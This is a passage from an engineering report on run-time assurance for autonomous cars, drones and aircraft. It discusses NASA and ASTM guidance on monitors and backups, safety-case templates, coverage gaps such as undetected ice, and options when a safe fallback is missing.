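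The city's records are incomplete too, because its staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it significantly undercounted those affecting transit. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four incidents.

Reports of failures also omit how often cars behaved correctly. The freeway recall report lists cars that entered construction zones but does not say how many zones other cars correctly avoided, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate or tell whether the June update reduced it. To evaluate a fallback, engineers would need a record of every time a car tried to stop or pull over, including where it stopped, how long it stayed, who had to go round it and whether anyone was close by when it moved again.

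## What standards and safety cases require when a condition is not met

Developers have no records of stops and pull-overs until a system is in service. Before then, they have to persuade a regulator, or their own managers, that the monitor and the backup will work. Two aviation documents describe what they should be able to show.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) sets out NASA's preliminary recommendations, mainly to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The industry standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM International, 2021), gives requirements for drones that may also suit crewed aircraft. It replaced a 2017 edition.

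### What NASA and ASTM ask for

Brat and Pai state both conditions of the safety argument almost directly. The monitored functions and variables "shall be observable", and engineers must verify that the backup is correct and safe from any viable state once the monitor triggers it. Brat and Pai also want the whole run-time assurance scheme to be less complex than the system it monitors, and easier to specify and validate.

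The recommendation on observability covers only the variables that designers have chosen to monitor. On its own, it would let the designers of a car with only a distance sensor monitor the gap, show that the gap is observable and leave out grip. Two other recommendations prevent this. The monitor's specification must include the requirements and assumptions from the safety analysis, and engineers must verify that the assumed operational domain matches the real one. If the analysts identify ice as a hazard, someone then has to show either that the car can detect it or that the car will never encounter it.

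The recommendations on observability and simplicity can also conflict. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out that a simple range check may not reveal whether a learned function's output is safe, and that additional monitoring can make the monitor harder to verify. For example, adding a camera and a neural network to detect ice may make the ice observable but complicate the monitor.

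The ASTM standard addresses observation mainly by requiring checks on data quality. An input manager sits between the sensors and the monitor. It drops or marks invalid values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and checks whether independently measured variables are consistent with known models of behaviour. It must also output the accuracy and delay of each value. The backup may use only data that the input manager has assured. These checks catch many sensor faults, but wrong data can also be consistent, as the readings from the two frozen sensors near Bilbao were. The input manager also cannot supply a variable that no sensor measures.

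ASTM's definition of *coverage* is more useful for finding gaps. Let D_M be the set of operating points at which engineers have assured, at design time, that some monitor will detect misbehaviour. Let D_R be the set at which they have assured that some backup will maintain or restore safety. The system's coverage is where the two overlap:

$$D_{RTA} = D_M \cap D_R$$

The designer must ensure that the system is used only there.

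Suppose the motorway car that first sees an obstacle from 80 m away has a monitor that is adequate only on roads without ice, and a braking backup that is adequate only if the truck is at least 55 m behind. The coverage is then ice-free roads with at least 55 m of clear space behind the car. The designer can't guarantee that space, because the truck driver can close up at any time. The car therefore needs a way to detect that it is about to leave its coverage and a safe way to respond, which are the same two conditions again. The ASTM standard treats operation outside the coverage as out of scope.

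The formula also counts a point as covered if any monitor and any backup work there, even if the monitor does not detect the problem that the backup solves. Engineers have to show separately that the two match.

ASTM allows a person to serve as the backup, which is hard to reconcile with its own example of ground collision avoidance. In that example, the pilot is the *unassured* function because a pilot's licence does not fully address the ways people fail. The same objection applies to a backup pilot who suddenly receives control.

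### Does the complex function still need assurance?

ASTM lets designers use run-time assurance instead of, or together with, conventional assurance of the complex function. A drone maker could then use a car component whose source code is unavailable, or upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. ASTM advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function, but does not prohibit it.

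Brat and Pai keep the usual obligations for the complex function. They argue that developers must demonstrate the safety of the integrated system, and that assuring the complex function adds a defence against hazardous interactions between its parts. The reliability bound for a possibly perfect override supports their position because it includes the complex function's own failure probability. Without evidence about that probability, the reliability claim depends entirely on the override.

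But a strict version of this rule would exclude most neural networks. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of machine-learning components or to demonstrate their assurance. Brat and Pai themselves say some of these problems remain unsolved even with run-time assurance.

Aviation's assurance levels, which run from A (the most demanding) to E, allow a compromise. Fenn and colleagues describe designs in which the monitor or the backup meets level A, while the complex function still needs assurance, but only to level C. This is reasonable if the monitor can detect the hazard and the backup can handle it. Developing the monitor's software to level A does not protect against ice if no sensor responds to it.

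### A test case for regulators

In 2023, Fenn and colleagues reported that the European regulator, EASA, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were preparing guidance on machine-learned components in aviation. The draft objectives covered the development process, but Fenn and colleagues found little guidance anywhere on choosing a safe architecture.

The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. A developer would have to show that the specified behaviour is what the stakeholders want (*intent*), that the product behaves as specified (*correctness*) and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm (*innocuity*). In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried this on a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the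 runway's centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored their study, but it is not FAA policy. They propose using the properties for the neural network and letting developers certify the conventional parts either the same way or under existing standards. They say this agrees with the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety.

The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, like the taxiing networks described earlier. Innocuity was the hardest property to argue, because engineers cannot divide a network into parts and trace each part to a requirement. The network may also give a wrong answer for an image that looks normal, and nothing inside the component can reveal the error. The team therefore specified three cameras, each with its own network, and had the flight management system compare the results. The flight management system must announce a failure if all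 three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

Paul and colleagues chose this comparison as a simple illustration, and it shows both gaps. The networks may agree on a wrong answer, because the listed requirements don't include using three different networks and darkness affects all three cameras. The chosen network's error measure was four to six times higher at night than in other conditions.

The other gap is that the aircraft still needs steering after the system announces a failure. The study's hazard assessment classes both incorrect steering and loss of steering as catastrophic. If the system detects bad data and stops using them, it exchanges one catastrophic failure for the other unless something else can steer. A pilot might be able to, but one of the two versions has no human supervisor. The delay is also a problem, because if each cycle took 0.1 s, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s would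 travel 60 m before the announcement. Paul and colleagues list how to detect network failures during operation as an open question.

### How a safety case exposes the gaps

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Each claim rests on narrower claims, down to ones that evidence can support directly, and a claim that nobody justifies becomes an assumption. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, and the team collected examples at workshops with defence staff and outside experts.

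Their template for a monitored sensor has three main claims: the learned sensor performs adequately, the guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region, and the recovery action brings it back. Three kinds of guard support the second claim. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the sensor is known to perform poorly, such as bad light. A health guard checks for signs of trouble in the network, such as an answer that changes when the image is altered very slightly. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against limits.

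Before going into this detail, the designer has to determine whether engineers can describe a safe and useful permitted region in terms that are easier to assure than the AI. The designer also has to determine whether the system can detect that it is leaving this region and act on it.

The table applies the template to the motorway car. The top claim is that the guard and the backup prevent collisions whatever the planner does.

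| Narrower claim | Evidence engineers can produce | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The guard measures the gap ahead to within 4 m | radar tests at known distances | none, within the tested conditions |
| The road allows braking at 5 m/s² | brake tests on dry and wet tracks | a measurement that reveals ice |
| The backup applies the brakes as specified | a proof of the controller and tests of the brakes | none |
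| Braking is safe in every state in which the guard may hand over | simulations in which drivers behind keep their distance | a guaranteed distance to the truck, or a verified alternative to braking |
| The guard does not fail for the same reason as the planner | separate computers and power supplies | tests of both in the same heavy rain and snow |

Suppose the developer cites a million kilometres driven without a collision as evidence that the road allows enough braking. A reviewer can ask how many of those kilometres were icy. If none were, the record supports the claim only for roads without ice.

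Bloomfield and colleagues list four ways developers can respond to a defeater: gather more evidence, simplify the design, narrow the claim, or change the argument, for example from "the guard is correct" to "the guard is reliable enough". Developers who narrow the claim to ice-free roads need new evidence that the car will never drive on ice.

The template gives much less help with the backup. Bloomfield and colleagues develop the claim about guards in detail but leave the claim about recovery undeveloped, because they assume that recovery uses conventional software that engineers can assure in the usual way. That is reasonable for a backup that only has to slow down or stop. But a lane-change planner can also be conventional software, and it still depends on the positions of neighbouring cars and predictions of what their drivers will do. A developer who only filled in the template might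 leave out the fourth row of the table.

Measurements during operation can reveal that a claim in the safety case was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *safety performance indicators*, which check less critical claims that support the main one. For example, a self-driving car might be meant to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. Frequent violations by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or the safety case. However, the car cannot count violations involving pedestrians it fails to detect.

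### Options when a condition fails

Once a safety case has exposed a gap, developers have several ways to respond:

| Option | If the monitor cannot see the hazard | If no simple backup is safe | What developers still have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operational domain | exclude places or weather with that hazard | exclude situations in which stopping is unsafe | the system stays in the domain or can leave it safely |
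| Add sensors or infrastructure | measure the missing variable | give a simple backup more time or space | the equipment works when the hazard is present |
| Add diverse guards in layers | catch some of the errors | call on the last backup less often | the last layer is assured and the layers do not all fail together |
| Assure the complex function | make its perception more reliable | need a backup less often | its failure rate is low enough in untested conditions |
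| Do not deploy | avoid the risk | avoid the risk | the alternative is not more dangerous |

A narrower domain works best when its boundary is physical. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated perception if it ran on its own isolated track. Similarly, if a drone is safe anywhere within a certain block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can check that it stays there. "Roads without ice" is a much harder boundary, since a road can freeze after the journey has begun. An operator could measure temperature instead of grip and suspend the service below 5 °C. The operator would then lose many days when the roads were safe, and would still need evidence about how often roads are icy above that temperature.

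Better sensing can sometimes make a simple backup usable again, as well as help the monitor. The motorway car detected the obstacle from 80 m away, which was too close to brake safely, but it could have braked safely from 115 m. A roadside camera that reported the obstacle early enough would therefore remove the need for a verified lane change. The operator would have to show that the camera and its radio link work in fog and during a power cut.

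Diverse guards can greatly reduce failures if their errors are independent. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, reach 0.991 by majority vote. But if heavy rain makes all five wrong in 5% of scenes, the majority is right in at most 95%, however well the sensors perform in the rest.

Combining sensors can also introduce faults. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car first detected her 5.6 s before the impact. Its sensor systems classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the software that combined them kept switching between these classifications. As a result, the car never determined where she was going. A guard that only had to detect an obstacle in the road would not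 have needed to classify her.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures, and the ones that offer strong assurance end in a guard that uses no machine learning. The assurance covers only hazards that this guard can handle. Automatic emergency braking is the obvious candidate for this guard, and a US rule will make it standard on passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. But tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing systems were only somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

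Developers might try to assure the complex function instead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that methods for guaranteeing a network's *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the network's output, have so far worked only for fairly simple systems. Robustness is also the wrong property to guarantee, because a network that misses a pedestrian in every version of an image is still robust. Developers need evidence that the network is accurate, and a test set can provide that only for scenes like those it contains.

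If none of these options closes the gap, the remaining choice is to not deploy the system, at least where the gap matters. How much risk is acceptable depends on the possible harm. Fenn and colleagues think a learned function with no monitor may be acceptable where the safety requirements are minimal, but probably not where they are moderate or higher. Restricting the system to situations the safety case covers, as with Waymo's cars, can keep some of the benefit.

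### How far to trust the AI

These choices reflect two views of how to make AI safe enough for critical work, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the *dependability* and *trustworthiness* perspectives. In the dependability view, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler components that they can assure. In the trustworthiness view, they try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions.

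Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability view. They argue that supporters of the other view often fail to assess realistically how much harm is possible, or how much confidence is needed to rule it out. But they see merit in both views and treat them as the ends of a spectrum. A system's place on it depends on how much its safety case relies on the AI behaving well. NASA combines the two views by recommending that developers both guard the complex function and assure it.

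The two views converge when a guard depends on perception. A guard that keeps a drone inside a block of airspace does not rely on AI, but a guard that has to know where pedestrians are usually must. If a conventional guard backs up the AI-based guard, the AI-based guard only has to make emergency stops rare, and modest evidence is enough to show that. If the conventional guard cannot detect the hazard, or can only respond by braking when a truck is following, the same modest evidence has to support a claim about safety, so even the dependability view requires assuring the AI.

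Bloomfield and Rushby suggest an approach to perception that might earn somewhat more credit. The car would use its current model of its surroundings to predict what its sensors should detect next. A large prediction error counts as a surprise and triggers a slower search for an explanation. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes from the sensor data, the car could keep the vehicle in its model, treat it as possibly hidden by a white truck that the sensors failed to detect, and change lanes as a precaution.

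This approach could help with people who disappear from view, as in the Cruise accident. But black ice that looks like a wet road causes no surprise until the tyres slip. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the approach to justify only modest confidence.

### An agenda for foundation models

The same questions arise for *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad data that can, for example, interpret images and text together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that use these models. The agenda relies on the Simplex architecture during operation, and foundation models may form part of the architecture's complex function.

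The system converts the output of learned perception into a *symbolic world model*, an explicit description of objects and their relationships, so that the monitor has something it can check. Each entry should include its uncertainty, its origin and the conditions under which it is valid. A component should report "unknown" when those conditions no longer hold. The developers use tests to set the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes, and Zheng and colleagues stress that these thresholds are not formal guarantees.

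They say that no monitor can directly check some properties, because these depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour. They also acknowledge that the world model may omit a pedestrian, and they count this gap between the model and the physical world among their four main research challenges.

They pay less attention to the backup. The agenda assumes that there is a safe controller simple enough to verify, and its examples include emergency braking, hovering, driving at restricted speed and collision avoidance. These differ greatly in difficulty. A vehicle can brake without knowing where anything is, although this may not be safe, but it needs the positions of other vehicles to avoid hitting them. If those positions come from the world model, and the monitor switches to the safe controller because the world model has become unreliable, the safe controller will use the same unreliable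 data.

The other three challenges are to turn informal requirements into precise specifications, to combine evidence about components into a claim about the whole system, and to keep a system certified as it changes. None of the four covers what to do when no simple backup is safe. That question will probably matter more as planners improve, because a planner that can handle a crowded junction or a busy motorway will take the machine there, and the backup must then be able to get it out.
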